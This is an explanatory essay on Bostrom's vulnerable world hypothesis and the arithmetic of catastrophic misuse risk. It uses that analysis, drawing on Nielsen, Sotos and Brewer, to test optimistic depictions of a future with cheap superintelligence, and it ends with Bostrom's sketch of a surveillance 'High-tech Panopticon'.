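# The vulnerable world hypothesis as a test of optimistic futures after AGI

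## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and cooperation between states become far stronger than they are now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and analyzed it in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). According to EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb is arguably an early version. The hypothesis concerns technology in general, but it bears on hopeful accounts of a future with very capable AI because such AI could give powerful technology to nearly everyone, including the few people who would use it for mass destruction.

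### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent. They also cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He uses "technology" broadly, so an ideology or a way of organizing people could also be a black ball.

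Bostrom admits that the picture is crude. Real researchers get hints about a ball's color before they draw it, and some inventions have to come before others. In a 2019 TED interview, available as Amara's *How civilization could destroy itself*, the host Chris Anderson objected that the urn makes the future look settled in advance. Bostrom replied that people who keep inventing will eventually draw all the balls, and that their choice lies in how they use them. If a technology gives millions of people destructive power, he needs only the weak assumption that some of them would choose to use it.

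Bostrom's main example is an altered history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. That difficulty, along with treaties, has kept the number of nuclear states to nine. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

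If Szilard keeps quiet, other physicists will make the same discovery, but if he explains why they should stop publishing, he spreads it himself. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the physicists who have lost their field will try to guess the reason, and some will guess right. Spies and careless employees will leak the secret, and scientists abroad would find it anyway. Controlling the ingredients works little better. After a few cities had been destroyed, a government could probably win support for seizing glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant police raids. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left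 who can build a bomb.

Bostrom argued that some things are easy to do on purpose but almost never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks on top of one another. He was answering Anderson's objection that if easy nukes were possible, natural processes would have set them off long ago and nobody would be here to discuss it. Michael Nielsen (2023) makes the same reply in more detail in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that chance produces only a tiny part of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the physics can search in the right place.

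Nielsen also describes a planet where the danger would be real. Its air is carbon dioxide and its sand is magnesium, with a thin inert coat on each grain. Fire is almost unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release its oxygen. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the sands. Until then, the idea would have sounded absurd. The example suggests that the absence of disasters so far is weak evidence against a hidden danger of this kind on Earth, though it doesn't make such a danger more likely.

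### The definition

Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which the present world has:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
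2. Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve their gravest coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. There are a great many actors, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them want money, power or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

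This anarchy exists among individuals as well as among states. Murders still happen in well-run countries that try hard to prevent them. A society can live with that failure rate as long as one murderer can kill only a few people.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression. The threshold is still far below human extinction because Bostrom wants to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government, and he thinks even people who dislike both would accept them to avoid something well short of extinction.

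Nielsen finds the definition somewhat problematic. Its first two features describe what a civilization lacks, and it is unclear what "governance" or "diverse motivations" would mean for beings very different from humans. This hardly matters for a paper about human societies, but it could matter more in a future where many of the actors are AI systems.

### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to cause devastation. The standard example is "easy nukes," a scenario in which nuclear weapons are easy to make.

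In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and face incentives to use them. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, notably missiles on submarines, so whoever struck first could expect retaliation. If submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have come through relatively unharmed. In a crisis, each government might then have attacked for fear that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) could have a similar structure, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

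In a Type-2b vulnerability, the devastation comes not from powerful actors but from a great many people who each have a reason to do something slightly harmful. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and electricity use might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

Type-0 covers bad luck. A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people who weigh the harms and benefits mistakenly decide to go ahead. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, so the greater risk is an error in their analysis. American scientists made such an error before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They predicted a yield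 of 6 megatons, but it was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

Both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability depend on incentives that appeal to normal people, while a Type-1 vulnerability needs only a few people with unusual motives. The Type-2 incentives make a first strike likely in one kind and cause emissions to pile up in the other. If only one in a million of those able to launch a first strike would ever do so, it would be less alarming that a handful of people could. With easy nukes, cities can burn even if almost everyone behaves well, because one in a million of the world's population is several thousand people.

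### How easy and how destructive

Whether a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how hard an attack is and how much harm a single attack does. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anybody can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This clearly qualifies. No single person could devastate civilization, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard, but hundreds of people could do it by each destroying one city, even without coordinating.

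In the "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky, few-kiloton device. Bostrom thinks this might not be enough to devastate civilization. Well-funded terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities would probably survive.

If five people could spend a year making a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, instead of a bomb, the case does qualify as a vulnerability. Bostrom calls it "moderately easy bio-doom". One success anywhere in the world would be enough, and he expects one within a few years in the default condition. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

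The expected harm from a technology is roughly the number of people able to attempt an attack, multiplied by the share who would, their chance of success, and the harm from each success. A technology can cross the threshold because attacks are very easy and moderately harmful, or because they are moderately easy and extremely harmful. A weapon that stays difficult to make may therefore still cross it if each attack does enough harm.

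The share who would attack is the least certain of these numbers. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack and could not be deterred, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He bases this on the range of human motives, which include ideological hatred, delusion, extortion and curiosity about what would happen. He also points to malicious hackers, some of whom have cut off city services for ransom, though he grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city. The figure is a guess, but even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still be about 80 such people, which is far too many if any one of them could kill billions.

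### Four routes to stabilization

Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world can still avoid catastrophe. He uses "stabilization" to mean changing the default condition enough that an existing vulnerability does not lead to one. He considers four ways to protect civilization: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He expects little from the first two.

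A general halt to technology would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom considers that unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. But he favors slowing some dangerous lines of research while speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium, and he would have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Such measures provide more time, but they don't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage even once technology is about as advanced as it can get.

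Bostrom suggests that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to destroy civilization with a future technology. The number could be one, ten or a thousand, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the required number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. That gap is a factor of two, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the possibilities range over three orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes about a tenth of the risk, and if they range over six, about a twentieth.

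Changing people's motives would help more in some other cases. When a weapon is new and only certain laboratories can make it, screening their staff could help a good deal for a few years. A first-strike standoff would be much less frightening if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden, and only a few governments would need persuading. In Type-2b cases, changing motives is again unlikely to help much. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some percentage of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took a saving of 2%, the change would prevent disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the saving falls between those two figures.

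More familiar safeguards also have gaps. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the discovery, and controls on materials fail if the materials are already widely available. Deterrence does not work on people who accept the consequences of getting caught.

The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom defines preventive policing as the capacity to stop individuals and small groups before they act, with extremely high reliability. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a recording device. Global governance is a reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between states. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter version for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe write that a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states could achieve it. They take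 no stand on which is best.

The two capacities address different threats. A state that could see everything inside its borders might stop its citizens from building easy nukes, but in a first-strike standoff the danger comes from the states themselves. An effective global authority could end the standoff by prohibiting the weapons, but that would not stop a lone attacker. Bostrom thinks the world would need both capacities against a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions, since a single state that refused to police its citizens would leave everyone else exposed.

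### How a vulnerability can close

A vulnerability can also end. In the easy nukes scenario, it begins when someone discovers the easy method and ends if a later technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. It would also end if civilization regressed so far that nobody could make the bombs, provided that none were left. If no protective technology is possible and no such collapse occurs, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom suspects that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

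How dangerous a technology is depends on more than physics. Nielsen points out that whether a given molecule can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, among other things. People can change some of these conditions. In the interview on Amara, Bostrom spoke of "golden balls" that would help protect against black ones, and said he did not know in which order they would come out.

AI could be a black ball or a protection against one. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, released as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom guessed that a black ball would most likely come from intermediate levels of AI, such as a tool for designing bioweapons that arrives before superintelligence. He added that AI, if it goes well, could protect against many other existential risks. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026),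 he judged that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. This leaves some room for optimism, because if the protective technology comes first, or soon after the weapon, the world might need drastic policing only for a while or not at all.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen names a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Many intermediate views are possible. Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, but he now doubts that the open and aggressive pursuit of basic science should continue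 forever.

Bostrom also does not claim that surveillance or global governance is desirable all things considered. He says that the hypothesis gives a reason in their favor, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He mentions several reasons against them, including that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might stop for good if a bad enough ideology captured a world government. He does not say which side is stronger. The hypothesis also supports only a fairly narrow power, the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. When Greenberg pressed him, he said that his gut sympathies were with individuals who defy the state, but that on reflection he was closer to agnostic.

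Some readers do not accept the disclaimer. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an EA Forum essay, its author cites Bostrom's statement that a general capacity to deal with black balls of the "easy nukes" kind would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. The author argues that, if the urn contains such balls, Bostrom explicitly advocates this surveillance. Strictly, Bostrom's statement is about what a general defense would require, and someone could agree with it and still decide that the defense isn't worth the surveillance. But the author has a point, because anyone convinced that the urn held such a ball, and that no narrower protection would work, would find it hard to accept Bostrom's premises and still reject the surveillance.

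### Hopeful pictures of life after AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Optimistic depictions of life after AGI include essays, scenarios, novels and worldbuilding exercises, in which people invent a future society in some detail. Good ones are hard to write. In the conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom said that most people can name several dystopias but would struggle to name one utopia, and that few existing utopias seem like places anyone would want to live. Greenberg gave a common reason for trying anyway: people need to work out where they want society to go as well as what they want to avoid. Bostrom had a more specific purpose for *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about what would give life meaning once technology had solved humanity's practical problems. He hoped that people in an AI company or a government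 would read it before they had to decide what kind of future to aim for. To get to the question of meaning, he set aside the problems of making AI systems do what people intend and stopping people from using them to do harm.

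## The argument from cheap superintelligence to policing

Bostrom could set misuse aside in *Deep Utopia* because the book is about meaning. An author who describes a whole society, in which everybody can consult a superintelligence, has less excuse, because there is an argument that such a society would not last without strong controls:

1. Superintelligence speeds up the discovery of destructive techniques.
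2. If superintelligence is cheap, those techniques reach a great many people.
3. A few of those people would use them.
4. Defences cannot absorb every attempt.
5. So a world that survives must police people, govern states or restrict access to the technology.

Most of these steps come from Bostrom and Nielsen. Each of the first four is a claim about the world that someone could reject. Some of these claims matter much more than others, and simple arithmetic helps show which.

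### The arithmetic

Suppose that N people are able to attempt an attack that would devastate civilization. Let p be the chance that any one of them makes an attempt in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. If they act independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − ps)^N

Here ps is the chance that a particular person attacks and succeeds, so (1 − ps)^N is the chance that none of the N people does. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore 1 − (1 − ps)^N. When that chance is small, it is very close to Nps.

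If a billion people have the capability and p is one in a million, there will be about 1,000 attempts a year. To hold the yearly risk near 0.1%, s must be about one in a million. If only 10,000 vetted people have the capability and p is the same, there will be one attempt a century on average, and s can be as high as one in ten.

| People able to attack | Attempts per year | Success rate that keeps yearly risk near 0.1% | Yearly risk if 1% of attempts succeed |
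|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | over 99.99% |

The value of p is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. It resembles Bostrom's guess of one person in a million, but his figure is a share of people, not a yearly rate. In a population of a billion, that share would be 1,000 attackers. If each attacked once over 50 years, there would be an average of 20 attempts a year, and defenders could let one attempt in 20,000 through. If all 1,000 tried every year, the original figure would apply.

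*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a model of the same form. It assumes a fixed number of independent actors who can each end civilization, and a fixed yearly chance that each one does. The median lifetime of the civilization is then roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the two numbers. To estimate how many people might be able to exploit some future genetic technique, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 in all. With that many people, civilization has an even chance of lasting a century only if each of them has a yearly chance of about one in 26 million of ending it.

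Sotos later used smaller numbers in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), where 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilization and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilization's median lifetime is then 231 years, or 23 years with 30,000 biologists. Putting a billion people into the same formula gives about six hours. That isn't a forecast, but it shows that a civilization with weak defences would not last long if a billion people could destroy it, even at a one-in-a-million attack rate. An author who wants to keep the billion people has to assume a lower attack rate or stronger defences.

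The formula also leaves things out, and some of the omissions make it too optimistic. Bostrom expects more people to consider such an attack once somebody has carried one out. Failures of defence are not independent either, because a method that gets through once will probably get through again. Suppose that engineers calculate s at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance they have overlooked a hole that a determined attacker would find. With 1,000 attempts a year, somebody would probably find any such hole, so the risk in the first year is about 1%, ten times the target. Defending against a billion people therefore takes both extremely good engineering and extremely high confidence that the engineers have not overlooked such a hole.

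People who want to destroy civilization may also seek the means to do it. Sotos points out that if even one person acquires the skills intending to use them, and is certain to do so, civilization's median lifetime in the model drops to zero. Vetting 10,000 people therefore helps only if it keeps that person out.

But the formula also assumes that a single success is enough to kill 15% of humanity. If each success destroys only one city, the requirement is much looser. A world with 1,000 attempts a year and a success rate of one in a thousand would lose about one city a year, which is horrifying but could go on for a long time without killing that large a share of humanity.

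### Faster discovery

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls the techniques at issue "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, inexpensive recipes that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today.

One candidate is mirror bacteria, which Nielsen described in a 2025 talk. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them and that they could spread unchecked. Researchers were pursuing some basic elements of mirror life until recently, when many of them published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. This is encouraging, since they recognized the danger before anyone had built the organism. But the field was small, and restraint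 is much easier to organize among a few laboratories than among everyone with access to a superintelligence.

Nielsen expects superintelligence to act as a "supercharger" for such discoveries, quickly finding recipes that people might have needed centuries to find, or might never have found. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly claims that sole possession of superintelligence would let a country "fast-track all future military innovation". Developers can't easily keep the useful discoveries and skip the harmful ones. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that people who learn to control a system well enough to improve outcomes can very often use the same control to make them worse. Gene therapy, for instance, uses modified viruses, and its designers need to understand side effects and how viruses avoid the immune system.

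The most substantial objection is that science needs more than intelligence. Scientists have to observe a great many facts about the world, some of them over long periods, so an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. Nielsen replies that robots could gather data faster and on a larger scale than people do. Nielsen accepts that some bottlenecks would remain and new ones would appear, but still expects a great acceleration.

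Nielsen also admits that much of the disagreement rests on intuition. Physicists and chemists tend to have a strong sense of how much power is latent in matter, while others, such as economists, tend not to. A detailed argument is hard to give, for three reasons. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe, discovering it doesn't take superintelligence. A convincing enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. And responsible people hesitate to publish instructions. These are good reasons not to be reassured by the lack of a detailed example, but they aren't evidence that a recipe for catastrophe exists.

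Sotos thinks the danger would remain even if superintelligence never arrived or did little for weapons research. "Savant" software, which far exceeds people in only one or a few fields, could help a malicious person design a pathogen, and it must exist before any system that excels at everything. Sotos concludes that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern. In the world with 3,000 dangerous biologists, adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to attack than they are shortens the median lifetime by only 28 days.

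That calculation counts the superintelligence as one more actor with its own chance of attacking. But a cheap superintelligence that helps anyone who asks raises the number of capable people from 3,000 towards a billion. So Sotos has a good case that the danger could come sooner and from simpler software, but not that cheap superintelligence would add little to it.

If no software speeds up discovery much, the argument still holds, but discovery moves at the pace of human science. The policy conclusion is then far less urgent, because people might have generations to build defences. Nielsen would probably leave the problem to those generations if superintelligence were not approaching.

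### Many hands

People who know how to make a weapon may still be unable to make or use it. Sotos counts only people who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet Sotos estimates that only about two people could end civilization with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, McPhee's account prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, probably because fissile material is so hard to get. Even if a superintelligence could explain to everyone how to make a bomb, they would still need that material.

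This is the most promising place to challenge the argument. Cutting the number of capable people from a billion to 10,000 makes the defenders' task 100,000 times easier, far more than anyone could hope to gain by improving people's motives. An author could describe a world where knowledge is freely available but some vital ingredient stays scarce.

Relying on scarcity for protection raises two difficulties. First, many hopeful futures also promise material abundance, and the systems Nielsen has in mind can act in the physical world as well as answer questions. If every household has a machine that can make nearly anything, scarcity no longer protects anyone. Second, scarcity usually has to be enforced. Fissile material is hard to produce, but the nuclear states also control it. Relying on an enforced bottleneck means accepting restricted access, which is one of the options in the argument's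 conclusion, so only a bottleneck that lasts without enforcement avoids that conclusion.

Developers could also try to build AI systems that refuse to give the dangerous help. That would reduce the number of capable people too, provided that nobody could get a system without the refusals.

### The few who would attack

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that very few people want a global catastrophe. Brewer separates groups that would use mass destruction to get something else, such as terrorists with political demands, from groups that want destruction for its own sake. Governments can sometimes negotiate with the first kind. The second kind, such as world-ending cults, won't negotiate, but they are much rarer and, other things being equal, should be less competent and less well connected. Of these people, only those with the necessary knowledge and means pose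 a threat.

Brewer also points out that terrible things already seem fairly easy to do, and that some people want to do them, yet global catastrophes keep not happening. So at least one of three things must be true: causing a catastrophe is harder than it looks, the people who want one are less competent than we might imagine, or existing prevention works better than we might imagine.

This is a good argument about the present, but it is weaker for a world with cheap superintelligence, which would make attacks easier and supply the competence that attackers lack. Only the third explanation, prevention, would be left. Since prevention today includes police and intelligence work, that explanation hardly shows that a future society could do without them.

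The Aum Shinrikyo cult offers evidence for both sides. According to Nielsen, it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties. The cult at first only predicted an apocalypse, but after it failed to win political power in 1990, its top leaders began trying to cause one, using weapons that most members knew nothing about. The historian Charles Townshend reports that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. So some people do want to cause mass death, and they can recruit scientists. But the cult's attacks killed dozens of people, not millions, as Brewer would expect if mass killing is harder than it seems. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the skill they lacked.

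Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10% of the Type-1 risk, which works as a reply to Brewer. He adds that if a single attacker is enough to cause catastrophe, reducing the number of willing attackers helps only if none remain.

But this answers a proposal to make the residual somewhat smaller, and Brewer argues that it may be far smaller than Bostrom supposes. If it is two orders of magnitude smaller, then by the method behind Bostrom's estimate the risk could fall by a third or more, depending on how wide a range of possibilities one allows. Brewer's objection therefore deserves more weight than the figure of 5 or 10% suggests.

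Even if this objection is right, a world with a billion capable people still isn't safe. If p falls from one in a million to one in 100 million, those people make ten attempts a year, and defenders can let through only one in 10,000. The objection is much stronger if access is also restricted. With 10,000 capable people and the lower p, there is one attempt every 10,000 years.

Nielsen offers a more hopeful reason to doubt that anyone would attack: interpersonal violence has fallen over the past four centuries, even as science and technology greatly increased what one person can do. A common explanation is that empathy, cooperation and better institutions have grown faster than the danger. If p kept falling fast enough, it might never matter that N was large. But the trend describes society as a whole, while the argument depends on a very small minority, who may not have followed it. Institutions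 are also part of the explanation, so someone who wants to abolish them has little reason to rely on the trend.

If nobody wanted destruction for its own sake, there would be much less reason to watch individuals, but there would still be a reason for global governance. States that don't want a war can end up in one, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike", and Nielsen notes that many people who don't want to destroy the world do want power over others.

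### What defence can absorb

Societies usually let people innovate and deal with problems as they arise, as they did when they responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen considers this approach the best reply to the whole argument and expects it to work well in the short term. But it depends on dangers arriving slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would discover threats quickly, while defences that need a whole society's cooperation would still develop only as fast as institutions can act.

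*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues instead that broad and fast technological progress can lower the risk of a black ball. A superintelligence that can design a pathogen could also design a vaccine. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pathogens, software and bombs.

Some recipes might defeat any defence, and Nielsen calls these dominant recipes for ruin. The clearest example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which Nielsen finds logically possible but implausible. Nielsen takes more seriously the possibility of self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings. Against a dominant recipe, s stays high whatever defenders build, so safety depends on keeping the number of capable people tiny or on never discovering the recipe.

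If defences can absorb nearly every attempt, the case for watching everyone fails. We would still have to build and maintain defences wherever an attack could do unacceptable harm. That too takes money and cooperation, but it is much less frightening than policing every person on Earth. The defences would have to be very reliable, though. With a billion capable people and the illustrative attack rate, a defence that stops 99.9% of attempts still lets one through every year.

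### From the premises to policing

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that N × p × s has to stay very small, not that universal surveillance is necessary. Restricting access lowers N. Deterrence, negotiation and better lives lower p. Defence lowers s, and so does policing that intercepts attackers before they finish. Global governance matters because a state that refuses to take part can leave millions of capable people outside the system.

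The argument that a society should watch everyone also needs the premise, which Brewer states explicitly, that surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk. Brewer doubts this and suggests that governments could restrict some publications, monitor purchases of dangerous materials, and screen people with access to dangerous knowledge the way intelligence agencies screen applicants.

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with such measures, for example by tracking key biotechnology equipment and improving background checks for laboratory staff. But he objects that each covers only some of the possible black balls. Governments can monitor a dangerous material once they know what it is, but in the "easy nukes" scenario the materials are glass, metal and batteries. So Bostrom and Brewer disagree partly about whether society needs protection from dangers nobody has thought of yet, or only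 from those it can identify.

Bostrom also doubts that society could wait for a specific danger to appear before building a general system of surveillance and interception. A reliable system would take many years to set up, but the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. This gives an optimist a reason to prefer safeguards that people would want anyway, such as better detection of disease outbreaks, since those can be in place before anyone knows which danger is real.

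### A matter of degree

Someone who rejects this argument may believe that no recipe for ruin exists, which is roughly Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis. Nielsen chose not to define it as the exact negation of Bostrom's hypothesis because he wanted a position that was interesting in itself.

Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. They treat it as obvious or decline to discuss the question, which amounts to the same assumption. He thinks the assumption made sense when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but that the last hundred years of science should have shaken it.

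By 2026 Nielsen had come to think it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not drive humanity extinct. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten its existence, although maintaining that threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. The path of technology is not fixed. There are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ones they pursue.

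The arithmetic supports this way of thinking, because there is no point at which a world suddenly becomes safe. A civilization that runs a 0.1% risk each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a century. At 1% a year the chance is about 37%, and at 10% it is close to zero. Time matters as much as the yearly risk, so over a thousand years even the 0.1% civilization has only a 37% chance. An author who promises a flourishing civilization for thousands of years therefore needs much better safeguards than one who describes life 20 years after superintelligence, for whom imperfect ones can be enough.

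### Five questions for a depicted world

Readers can test how well a depicted world, whether it comes from an essay or a novel, copes with the argument by asking five questions:

1. How many people hold the capability? What counts is the number who could carry out an attack, including any who could steal or copy the technology. A world with a billion personal superintelligences may have few such people if none of the systems will help with weapons.
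2. What stops those who would use it? The answer might be police, a system that refuses, a scarce material or a very good defence. General goodwill is not enough unless the author explains why even the rarest and most hostile people share it.
3. Who runs that safeguard? A government, a company, a network of citizens and an AI system would each have different opportunities to abuse it, and each would need someone able to correct it.
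4. What happens where the safeguard fails, or where a state refuses to adopt it? If one success can kill billions, a single gap endangers everyone. If the damage stays local, a society can learn from its failures.
5. Does the text say so, or must the reader supply the answer?

The last question keeps the comparison fair, because readers can make almost any future look safe or doomed, depending on their sympathies, by imagining a benevolent superintelligence that quietly intercepts every attack or a weapon that nothing could stop. An author may have good reasons for leaving the subject out, especially in a short story about something else. The omission means the author hasn't explained how the society survives, but it doesn't show that the society would collapse.

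## Futures that accept surveillance and strong world institutions

An author can answer the five questions by accepting the argument's conclusion and describing a future with close surveillance and an authority that can overrule states. Few hopeful authors openly argue for this. Bostrom gives the most detailed reasoning for it, without endorsing it, and several imagined worlds include similar arrangements with much less explanation.

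### Why interception

The case for interception starts with the people whom punishment can't deter. Bostrom thinks that, with a sufficiently destructive technology, these people would make deterrence inadequate even if every attacker were certain to get caught. Prison also keeps offenders from repeating a crime, but that does little good after an attack has killed billions. Someone therefore has to intercept attackers after they decide to attack and before they do it.

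Secrecy and controls on materials can each stop some weapons but not others. Interception covers more cases because it can work even when the ingredients are common and the builder doesn't fear punishment. If the police can see someone assembling the glass, metal and battery, it matters less that all three are sold everywhere.

Even so, interception won't work against every threat. Bostrom says its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour nobody wants to ban. Work on an "easy nukes" device would be easy to distinguish, since few people have an innocent reason to build one, but assembly might take only minutes. A pathogen could take months, but a biologist making one may look much like a colleague working on a vaccine, so observers would have to understand the work about as well as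 the biologist does. Bostrom still thinks that a state making full use of 2019 technology could stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range, and better AI would presumably extend that.

Surveillance looks better when compared with what a frightened government might otherwise do. Bostrom imagines a state without universal monitoring that jails anyone who, according to some unreliable set of indicators, has more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support this policy, even if it meant locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Constant surveillance would at least keep those innocent people out of jail. But this comparison favors surveillance only if the danger is real and visible, because until a city has been destroyed, the alternative to surveillance is ordinary life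 rather than mass detention.

The same reasoning leads to strong world institutions, because one country without monitoring could endanger all the others. Bostrom compares even an otherwise admirable country that refuses monitoring on constitutional privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other states would have grounds for complaint, and an effective global authority could make the country comply.

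### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom briefly sketches what very intensive surveillance could look like. He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe any inmate at any time.

Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which AI programs interpret in real time, classifying what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. Most recordings presumably go no further. If a program detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night.

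A "freedom officer" there watches the video on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or request a better view. If that isn't enough, the officer can send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. In the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may arrest them.

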